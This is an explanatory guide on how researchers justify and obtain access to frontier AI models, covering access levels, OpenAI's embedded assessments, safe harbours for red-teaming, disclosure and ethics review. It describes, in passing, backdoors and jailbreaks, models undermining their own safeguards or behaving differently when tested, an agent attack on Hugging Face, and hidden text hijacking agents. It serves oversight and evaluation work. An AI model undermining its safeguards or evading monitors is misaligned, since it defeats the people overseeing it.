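Whether a study needs usage records can depend on whether it compares models or estimates a rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a comparison between artificial tests and production, meaning real use. Models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in production than in similar test cases, but models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production. An outside researcher could therefore rely on the test to some extent to learn which of two models respects warnings more, but would need usage records to learn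 how often a model ignores them in production.

### What outputs alone can't establish

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) brings together much of the research on what access different questions need. It draws heavily on a 2024 paper in which Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Casper also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the two papers are not independent support for that view.

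The central argument is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding by Casper's team that black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. A trigger might be a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Trying all 10 million billion such sequences would take more than 300 years at a million requests a second. A researcher with white-box access can use gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output, to search in promising directions, though she may still miss the trigger.

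Applicants who expect to find a failure can often manage with black-box access, because a single harmful reply proves that a model can produce one, and a paid API is enough to find it. Those who hope to show that a model never produces such replies, or lacks a dangerous ability, usually have a stronger case for more access, because they have to rule out inputs they didn't try.

Safeguards on a commercial model can also hide what the model is able to do, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Testing a helpful-only version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, would show whether the model is unable to answer or is refusing to.

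Companies can give researchers deeper access without handing over a model's weights. In a 2023 report on structured access, Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager considered how a controlled interface could give outside researchers more than inputs and outputs. A researcher might use one to read activations or fine-tune a model while the weights stay on the company's servers. Charnock and colleagues also cite the report on help that is easier for companies to provide, such as details of their tests. To interpret a company's published score, outsiders may need to know how it sampled the replies and whether it tested a specially fine-tuned version. A researcher with that question should request the information rather than access to the model.

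Some questions are about events before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of the final checkpoint, the last saved version of a model before release, are insufficient. Serious failures can happen while a company is using a model internally, many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The post's main example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it does this kind of work, but the first reason is hard to dispute, since no test of a released model can show what an earlier version did inside the company.

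### Three proposed levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to give companies, evaluators and regulators a common vocabulary. They connect the levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, a word the code does not define exactly. The last column of the table gives the code's terms for different standards of practice.

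| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might suit | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: inputs and outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as output probabilities, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities | "The state of the art" |
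| AL3 | White-box: full access to activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results | "More innovative" processes |

A company can disclose different amounts of information about its training data. At the minimal level, it might list the topics it excluded. At the substantial level, it would say what proportion of the data concerned subjects with both harmless and dangerous uses. Comprehensive disclosure would include a full breakdown of the data and a controlled way to search it.

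A proposal also needs to give a reason for its timetable, which is part of the access it requests. The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. According to Charnock and colleagues, teams with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

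The levels come from existing literature and discussions with experts, and the match with the EU code is the paper's own interpretation. The levels concern dangerous capabilities, so they fit many studies poorly. The salary researcher, for example, might want reasoning traces but no information about the training data. Charnock and colleagues put raw reasoning traces and helpful-only models in the black-box category, although companies usually withhold both from customers. An applicant who asks for "black-box access" could easily receive less than she meant, so she should name each item she wants.

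In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly say that access should be proportional to an audit's scope and to the confidence readers want to place in it. At the lowest of their four levels of assurance, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but this isn't yet feasible. A team checking whether a company's published account is honest therefore needs more access than a team that takes the account as given, even if both study the same model.

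### What access costs the provider

Deeper access can expose trade secrets even when the evaluator never sees the weights. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which output probabilities revealed details of a model's architecture, including its size. People who evaluate several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Information about safety filters could help attackers get round them, and a malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model directly, for example to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. They argue mainly by analogy, as there is little public evidence on how often evaluators of AI models leak information.

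The demand on staff time is more certain. Employees have to set up accounts, prepare records, answer questions and supervise a long evaluation, which might delay a release. One remedy is to appoint a single employee to coordinate the work. Another is to follow a published standard, so that the two sides spend less time negotiating.

An applicant can reduce these risks by offering in the proposal, for example, to read documents in a room at the company, use an account that expires on a fixed date, and accept a log of every file she opens. These limits follow what security specialists call least privilege, the principle that people should have access only to what their role requires. A proposal that passes the necessity test already meets most of that requirement.

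Sometimes a study needs only a one-word answer from the company. OpenAI once attested to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR had to trust OpenAI's statement, but neither side had to arrange to transfer confidential reports.

Privacy-preserving tools could replace some of this trust with technical guarantees. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The company loads its model, the researcher loads her test questions, and only the agreed result comes out. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In principle, a company could use one to prove that a particular salary survey was not in its training set. The Dailymotion pilot described earlier used a simpler arrangement,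 in which the company ran the researchers' code on its own records.

These tools are not yet in routine use. Charnock and colleagues say the tools must become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate, and enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. An enclave also can't show that the company loaded the right records. An applicant can offer to use such a tool, but she should also describe a simpler arrangement in case the company can't support the tool.

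### The embedded assessments of November 2026

In an embedded assessment, outside researchers work inside a company with access to internal models or records. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI named the first four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers; METR; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models.

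OpenAI gives assessors access to only some internal resources, "based on what each evaluation needs", according to the company, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The resources include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
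| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints from the run, transcripts of training and tests, monitoring records | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, raw reasoning traces, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |
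| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

Apollo's assessment has the clearest link between hypotheses and access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it aligned or under control. OpenAI states them as claims, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes. Each calls for different evidence:

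1. **Training did not incentivise subversion.** Apollo needs training data, the rewards that the model received and checkpoints from different stages. A released model is only the end product.
2. **Strong evaluations do not elicit subversion.** An API would be enough to test public models, so the case for more rests on the unreleased ones and on OpenAI's own test results.
3. **Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.** Only OpenAI has records of what its models did inside the company.
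4. **The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.** Apollo needs raw reasoning traces and the records of what OpenAI's monitors flagged.

The pairing of claims with evidence is partly inference, because OpenAI describes the access for a whole stage of the assessment rather than for each claim. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, confirms that Apollo will receive reasoning traces and rewards where available and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints.

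The claims are testable, but not equally so. One clear case would disprove the third claim, but no sample of records could fully confirm it. Suppose OpenAI's models had produced a million internal transcripts, and Apollo read 3,000 of them at random and found no subversion. About 1,000 transcripts could still contain it. If OpenAI chose the 3,000, the sample would not support even that limit. A proposal that relies on company records should therefore state who draws the sample. The second and fourth claims need thresholds, because "strong" and "detectable" could mean many things.

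Goodfire's assignment contains no comparable claim. Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI find and fix problems in training. This may be valuable, but without a stated question, an outsider can't tell whether the access is too much or too little.

### Limits on contact and publication

Apollo may speak only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

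OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. It can also ask for redactions, including of the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers might learn what Apollo concluded without being able to check the evidence.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar restrictions. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can study at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. An academic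 could include the same commitment in almost any proposal, since it puts very little burden on the company and lets readers see where evidence is missing.

### Critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics mainly object that this is much less than Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, recalls that, despite Altman's pledge, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left.

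Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors can investigate. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI's own terms support the criticism. The company acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. In its proposal, METR said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

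OpenAI replied to the radio report that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for giving statements about things they learn informally. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't explain why the pilot fell short of a commitment Altman had already made.

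The dispute shows a weakness in the necessity test. An applicant can name the result she wants only if she already knows what to look for. Von Arx values conversations with employees because they reveal problems outsiders have overlooked, which an applicant can't specify in advance. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. If all access must serve an agreed claim, assessors may never raise questions outside those claims.

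Exploratory studies need a different kind of justification. OpenAI has accepted such studies before, and its *strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams used their own methods on early checkpoints to arrive at a claim. An applicant could name the records and period she wants to study, explain why surprises are likely there, and ask for a procedure to extend the scope if she finds something. METR worked in a similar way, with freedom to set priorities within a single training run, although OpenAI chose the boundaries.

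Wider access also creates more work than a small team can do. When Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October 2026, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The team investigating the Hugging Face attack, for example, had six days on site and so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. One person reading 10,000 transcripts at five minutes each would need about 21 weeks of full-time work. A proposal that asks for that many should say who will read them or how the team will check the software that does.

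### Whether a justification gives too much away

To justify access, an applicant has to tell the company what she suspects. If she writes that she wants the monitoring records for March because she thinks the monitors missed something, the people who run the monitors will know what she might criticize. They could refuse the request, give her only harmless records or fix the problem before she arrives. A fix may be good for the public, but it would mislead her about how the system had behaved.

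A company can't scope access without knowing the research question, because it has to find the right records, remove personal details and decide which employees can explain the records. All of OpenAI's embedded assessments begin with an agreed scope for this reason. Without a stated question, a company also can't tell whether a researcher needs sensitive material or would merely like to have it.

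Both points are right, but they concern different parts of a proposal. A company needs to know the question, the system, the records and the dates, but not the test items or the threshold at which the researcher will call a result a failure. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors define their own criteria and protecting those criteria against gaming, while still giving companies a chance to correct factual errors. The salary researcher could say that she is studying differences between advice to men and women without revealing her sentence patterns. She could also file the full plan with a registry that keeps it private until the study ends, so that she could later prove she hadn't changed it.

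The company that runs the model can read a researcher's prompts as soon as she sends them, unless the two sides use something like a secure enclave. She can get some protection by using a fixed snapshot of the model and a fresh set of items for the main experiment. If she needs records, she can ask the company to preserve everything from the relevant period before she explains which part interests her most.

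*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay need not weaken a study if the report dates each observation and describes the system as it was then. The study is at greater risk earlier, while the company knows the question and the researcher has no data. She can shorten that period by collecting whatever she can through public channels before she applies. She can collect all the data for the salary experiment this way, because API customers don't have to tell OpenAI what they hope to find.

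## Rules, permissions and publication terms

People who use an API don't have to reveal their hypotheses, but they do have to follow the provider's rules, even if they receive free credits. OpenAI tells recipients of its credits that they must still obey its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic doesn't exempt its recipients either. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) made the usage policy part of the customer's contract, so a researcher who broke the policy also broke the contract.

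The salary study raises no difficulty, since people ask chatbots about pay every day. The rules matter when a study requires something that customers may not do. For example, the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibits customers from circumventing the company's safeguards. A researcher testing how easily those safeguards fail has to try to circumvent them, and her prompts look much like those of someone with bad intentions to OpenAI.

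Anthropic takes action when an organisation's prompts reach certain rates of violation, though it doesn't list the rates on the programme's page. It also advises research programmes with many members to run everything through one account. If one member tests safeguards, the whole group could lose access, so the group should raise this with Anthropic before the work begins.

### Other routes for adversarial testing

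In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, researchers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic offers two routes for this outside the credit programme. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to start an internal approval process. If the request is approved, Anthropic labels the account as exempt. Researchers who study jailbreaks can apply to the Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which rewards people for finding jailbreaks.

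The first route is useless to someone who knows nobody at the company. The second is better suited to finding a failure than to measuring how often failures occur, as is the Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March. The bounty covers attacks in which hidden text takes over a user's AI agent, but only if they work at least half the time. An attack that works on 10% of attempts would not qualify, even though it could matter a great deal in a product with millions of users.

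OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this programme but handles some through private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks. Successful applicants to its biological risk bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement. A doctoral student who needs a publishable chapter should read that agreement before starting work.

Other researchers who receive a warning or lose their account during safety research can appeal through OpenAI's help centre if they think the company made a mistake. According to *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, an article from the Vietnamese news outlet Kiến Thức, an appeal should briefly explain the purpose and context of the work. Opening a new account to get round the ban can count against the user. The article also says that the major providers have published no uniform time limit for deciding appeals.

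A security researcher known as log4j says OpenAI disabled his ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after he wrote about taking control of a Samsung television. He says he had not used OpenAI's products to find or exploit the flaw. By 28 October 2026 OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the ban, and his account alone can't show whether it was a mistake. A researcher in his position could lose weeks of work, so it is sensible for a team to copy every reply from the model to its own storage each day.

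### Describing sensitive work in a proposal

A proposal should say plainly when a study will touch on a prohibited subject. The reviewer doesn't need the prompts for this, and a proposal that may pass through many hands is a poor place for them. A general description can cover:

- the categories of the usage policy that the study will touch, in the provider's own words
- the approximate number of such requests, and the dates between which the team will send them
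- the people and accounts that will send them
- where the team will store harmful replies, and who may read them
- what the team will leave out of its publications.

Concealment can get an ambiguous project blocked. In 2026 Anthropic blocked several users whose work looked close to bioweapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Anthropic could not tell whether their aims were benign, but it acted because the subject was sensitive and the users had tried to hide both their location and the purpose of their work.

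Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises credit holders that its staff will look up their proposal before suspending a flagged account, though researchers asked for almost exactly that in 2024.

### The safe-harbour proposal of 2024

A safe harbour is a provider's promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to adopt one. It reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, the chatbot company Inflection and the image-generator company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had done so most often.

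Most of the details were withheld to protect the researchers. In the case that was described, an artist showed that Midjourney's software could reproduce copyrighted images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation and gave no refunds, so he lost hundreds of dollars.

This evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how common they were. It comes largely from informal conversations among the paper's 23 authors and their colleagues and, as they acknowledge, leaves out people who were too worried to start research. The authors also feared lawsuits, though their examples of legal action against researchers come from computer security and social media. They were most concerned about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits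 over breaking technical protections on copyrighted work.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive conflicting terms of service and not sue researchers under either law. Companies can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues also wanted governments to issue their own guidance. Under the technical safe harbour, a company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, would not restrict research because it might hurt the company, and would reinstate any accounts it had wrongly suspended.

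They thought the most important condition of the legal promise was that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith. At the time, Anthropic and Meta both reserved that judgment for themselves. A promise like that does little to reassure someone whose findings embarrass the company.

In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the rules cover, avoid harming users, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

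### How Appendix C would work

In Appendix C, Longpre and colleagues sketch a procedure in which a researcher first submits a form to the company. The form gives her name, API key, affiliation, research focus and timeline, and lists any sensitive topics that would break the usage policy. They call this preregistration, although it records her aims and account rather than a hypothesis and an analysis plan.

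When the company's software flags an account, staff look for a matching form. If there isn't one, they can suspend the account as usual. If there is, they consider three factors before deciding whether to exempt it:

1. whether the account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution
2. whether the violations fit the topics and dates on the form
3. whether there is any evidence that the researcher has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw without notice.

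Suppose a researcher registers a March-to-May study of how models respond to requests for help with fraud. If the company flags her account in April for prompts about fraud, the prompts match the study she registered. If it flags the account in August for prompts about malware, neither the topic nor the dates match, and the company has good reason to think that she has changed her plans or that someone has stolen her key.

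A company that still had concerns could suspend the account and give its reasons to the researcher's supervisor or institution. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, under published criteria and within a fair time. The paper suggests 30 days, which is tolerable in a year-long study but could use up half of a two-month one, so a short project would depend more on staff reading the form before they act.

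Attackers could pose as researchers to claim protection. Longpre and colleagues respond that protection would depend on how people behaved, which the company could check afterwards, and that a university's involvement would deter most impostors. They concede that the trade-off needs more evidence. The affiliation test would probably also have excluded the artist in their main example, unless a research institution had been willing to vouch for him.

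### What providers have adopted since

Before the paper came out, OpenAI saw an early draft and extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat ambiguous. In a July 2024 copy of its bounty rules, OpenAI promised protection for "model issues research" that followed those rules. As of June 2026, its security disclosure page contains no safe-harbour promise and refers readers to the bounty programme's rules. Applicants who intend to rely on the promise should therefore save a dated copy of the current rules.

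Many companies protect only security research, in which people look for ways to break into a system or steal data. IBM (2025), for instance, defines good-faith research as testing or investigating a security flaw. Research showing that a model gives dangerous advice might not qualify. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, asked the US government to help close this gap.

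In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties for others, published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, the most direct successor to the 2024 proposal. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party pursues a claim. It applies only to systems the organisation owns or controls.

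Adoption of HackerOne's framework is voluntary. HackerOne names Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the framework. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside security research, and that neither company replied to CyberScoop's questions.

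The table compares what Longpre and colleagues asked for with the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

| Proposal of 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No legal action over good-faith research on model behaviour | Promised in 2024 for research that follows its bounty rules | Disclosure policy centres on security vulnerabilities |
| Exemption from enforcement of the usage policy | None for credit holders | None for credit holders; possible for approved collaborators of employees |
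| Check of the research plan before suspension | Not promised to credit holders | Not promised to credit holders |
| Appeal after suspension | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit for the appeal | No uniform limit published | No uniform limit published |

Anthropic's appeal form is an improvement, since Longpre and colleagues found no appeal process there in 2024. But neither company has made the central idea of Appendix C, a registered plan that staff consult before they suspend anyone, a general right. Anthropic's label for approved collaborators comes closest. HackerOne advises researchers to ask before they start if the rules are unclear, and a written answer from the provider is worth attaching to the proposal.

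The term "safe harbor" can also cause confusion, because Brundage and colleagues use it to mean reduced penalties for a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violations. Such a provision would not help an outside researcher.

### Reporting flaws and publishing results

Providers' publication terms are fairly generous for ordinary API research. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, which applicants for credits should read before they apply, OpenAI welcomes research papers about its API, including work on weaknesses, safety problems and bias, and requires no approval. In an older version, it invited but did not require researchers to give advance notice of a paper. The 2026 version omits the invitation. OpenAI says it may take "appropriate actions", which it doesn't define, to protect users when a paper concerns security or misuse.

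OpenAI also asks researchers to report safety and security issues immediately through its vulnerability disclosure programme. But its separate policy on assigning identification numbers to security flaws excludes jailbreaks and other unsafe model behaviour, and directs those reports to dedicated channels. A researcher could therefore be unsure where to report a finding about a model's behaviour. She can ask OpenAI in advance and name the channel in her proposal.

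Anthropic asks for more coordination. In its disclosure policy, quoted by CyberScoop, it tells researchers not to reveal a vulnerability to the public or third parties without notice from the company. It also says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

A proposal can cover these points in a short timetable. Suppose a team discovers a way around a safety filter on 10 March and reports it the same day. After the usual 90-day wait, it could publish the details from 8 June. If the conference deadline is in May, the team can submit a paper that describes the type of flaw and how often it occurs but leaves out the working prompts. OpenAI requires people who report security incidents to share the information unconditionally, so the team probably can't make its report depend on an agreed publication date. It should state the date in the proposal instead.

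The salary study needs no such delay. If the model recommends lower pay to women, keeping the result secret would protect nobody, because no attacker would exploit it. The researcher could send OpenAI her findings when she posts the paper.

Special access usually comes with stricter terms, such as the redactions in embedded assessments. When OpenAI offered safety researchers an unreleased model, its *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited them to safety research and allowed the company to review their prompts and stop their access. Before accepting, an applicant should find out whether the provider can delay, edit or block a paper, and should disclose any such power in the paper.

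### Conflicts of interest

A researcher who accepts free credits from the company she is studying might be more cautious about criticizing it because she hopes for further access, even though a thousand dollars is unlikely to corrupt anyone. She can address this by disclosing the credits, any payment from the company, shares in it, past employment there or co-authors who work there, and whether the company saw the paper before publication.

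*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) is a good model for disclosure. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University who studied programmes that give academics access to AI, states that she has access through one of them, that its provider had no part in the design, analysis or writing, and that she has no competing financial interest.

Under Anthropic's exemption for collaborators, people who already work with its staff can most easily get permission to attack Claude. Their results may be sound, but a team should explain in its paper how it obtained the exemption so that readers don't assume the work was independent of Anthropic.

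### Personal data and ethics review

The salary researcher needs no personal data for her API experiment, because she invents the users. But if she asks the women in her trial to explain their salary requests and has a model sort the explanations, she will be sending participants' words to a company, and she has to tell them so in the consent form.

The researcher also has to tell participants accurately how long the company keeps their data, which can vary by model. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for its Claude Fable 5 model so that it could investigate jailbreaks, according to a statement reproduced in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*. A promise that nobody would keep participants' answers after the day of the study would have been false for that model. The researcher can avoid much of the problem by removing names, employers and towns before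 sending anything, or by running an open-weight model on her own computer.

In the same statement, Anthropic announced that it was disabling Fable 5 and another model for all customers. The US government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Few applicants could have planned for that, but a team with members from several countries should name a second model it could use.

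Providers have privacy rules too. OpenAI forbids customers from aggregating or profiling people's private or sensitive information without those people's authorisation. A study of donated chats could break this rule, because donors can't consent on behalf of the friends they wrote about.

An ethics committee considers the risks to people in a study. Its approval doesn't exempt researchers from a provider's usage policy or other rules, and an award from OpenAI doesn't replace the committee's approval. A study that sends only invented questions to a model usually has no human participants, though some universities want a committee to confirm this. If people will read violent or abusive replies to grade them, the proposal should describe what they will see and allow them to stop.

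### Clearance from the researcher's own institution

A university might not allow its staff to use a product even after the provider and the ethics committee agree. Lavinda calls this difference between receiving access and having permission to use it the authorisation gap. She looked for it in the public terms of access programmes as they stood on 19 September 2026. From 15 candidates, she included ten that offered advanced AI, or computing for it, to academics or nonprofits, had public terms, and were open or due to reopen. Six of these, including both credit programmes described earlier, belonged to AI companies.

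The saved pages were then classified twice under ten headings, each time with the help of an AI model and without access to the other pass's results.

| Feature of the ten programmes | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| States at least one eligibility condition | 9 | 9 |
| Does not state how long access lasts | 6 | 6 |
| Reports no measure of use or outcomes | 7 | 7 |
| Does not say who is liable or accountable for use | 5 | 7 |
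| Does not establish a clear path from award to use without the institution | 8 | 9 |

Lavinda had expected to find many hidden prerequisites, meaning steps that a researcher's institution had to take but that the eligibility rules didn't mention. Both passes found only three across all ten programmes, and she reports that her hypothesis failed. She found instead that the organisers explain who may apply much better than they explain what happens after an award.

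Some of the numbers are less reliable than they appear. The last row combines definite, possible and unclear cases. The first pass found only one definite case, and the second found none. Agreement was low on that item (Cohen's kappa 0.275) and on liability (0.355). The two passes agreed perfectly on duration, but both recorded no duration for the NAIRR Pilot, although the guide by Dahan and colleagues gives a twelve-month limit. "Not stated" therefore means that the saved pages lacked the information, and an applicant may find it elsewhere. Both passes were model-assisted and could share a misreading, which agreement between them would not reveal.

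The second part of the study describes Lavinda's own attempt to use an award at an unnamed American university. She had received a workspace with 25 seats for a scientific team. The university's policy told staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with published research and other unrestricted data, and what approval they would need. The system automatically created a ticket, but eighteen days later nobody had given her a decision, asked for documents or told her who was responsible. She still had no reply when she published the paper.

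This is one case, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. The account, including the starting date, comes from the person who was waiting. Eighteen days is not an extraordinary wait for a university office, and staff may have been working on the request without telling her. Still, a researcher can get stuck even when a programme has few hidden prerequisites. Here the obstacle was in the university's rules, which a search of providers' web pages would not find.

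Lavinda recommends that universities publish a route for awards of this kind, and her list of what it should contain also works as a set of questions for an applicant to send to the IT or research office:

- Who receives the request, and who makes the decision?
- What documents does that person need?
- Which kinds of data may the team use with the product?
- How long does a decision usually take, and who can help if it is late?

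The best time to ask the university is before submitting the proposal, or on the same day at the latest. A researcher who applies to OpenAI in early July will not receive credits before October, so her university has three months to decide while she waits. If she asks only after the credits arrive and the decision takes three months, she will have nine months left to use credits that expire after twelve.

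## How proposals are judged

A university's approval lets a researcher use an award, but she still has to win one. When OpenAI reviews applications for API credits, it checks that the research is relevant, that it fits the programme's objectives and priorities, and, to guard against fraud, that the applicant and her institution are genuine. None of these checks concerns the quality of the research design. A good design probably helps, because a reviewer can't judge the relevance of a vague study, but OpenAI doesn't promise to prefer the better of two relevant proposals.

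Anthropic gives credits to researchers working on safety and alignment topics it considers high priority, but the programme's page doesn't list those topics. It receives thousands of applications each month, and sometimes thousands in a single week. It reserves the right to reject an application for any reason and doesn't explain its decisions. It notifies only successful applicants, promptly after the monthly review.

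Anthropic says it reviews every application carefully, but reviewers may have little time for each one. If 3,000 applications arrived in a month and ten employees split them over one eight-hour day, each application would get about a minute and a half. Anthropic doesn't publish its staffing and may start reading before the Monday on which it decides, but applicants should still put the research question in the first sentence.

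The salary study could easily be accepted by OpenAI and rejected by Anthropic. It fits OpenAI's interest in the societal impact of AI, but a reviewer at Anthropic might decide that advice about pay has little to do with alignment. The researcher couldn't judge the quality of the study from either decision.

Anthropic's 2026 rules for the AI for Science programme describe something closer to scoring. Anthropic promises an "objective evaluation" of the answers on the form, followed by a check that the project wouldn't speed up harmful biology, and gives credits to the highest-scoring eligible applications. But it doesn't publish the scale or the weights, and it chooses the winners "in its sole discretion". The rules do exclude Anthropic's employees, their immediate families and their households.

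### How public funders compare

Reviewers for the NAIRR Pilot focus most on practical matters, such as the team's readiness and its estimate of the resources it needs. Applicants can check much of this themselves with simple arithmetic.

NSF, the US science agency that coordinates the Pilot, judges ordinary research grants differently. It uses two published criteria, intellectual merit (a project's potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). For both, reviewers consider how original the idea is, whether the plan is sound and includes a way to measure success, and whether the team is qualified and has the resources it needs. NSF used these criteria for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an AI safety programme it ran in 2023 with the charitable funder Open Philanthropy.

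NSF also sends applicants the written reviews of their proposals, without the reviewers' names. A rejected applicant can see whether the reviewers misunderstood her sample or thought the question unimportant. Applicants for OpenAI's or Anthropic's credits have no right to see the reviews of their proposals.

No large access programme appears to publish scored reviews, even with names removed, so outsiders can't tell how often two reviewers agree, or whether well-connected applicants do better than others with equally good proposals. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from grant panels and academic conferences.

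### When a public authority decides

Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, national regulators rather than companies decide which researchers can obtain internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. The regulator that vets the researchers is called a Digital Services Coordinator. For many of the largest American platforms, this is the Irish regulator, because the companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

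Researchers have to show that they:

- belong to a research organisation and are independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- can keep the data secure and confidential, and have described how
- need the data and the period of access they request, in proportion to the purpose of the research
- will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

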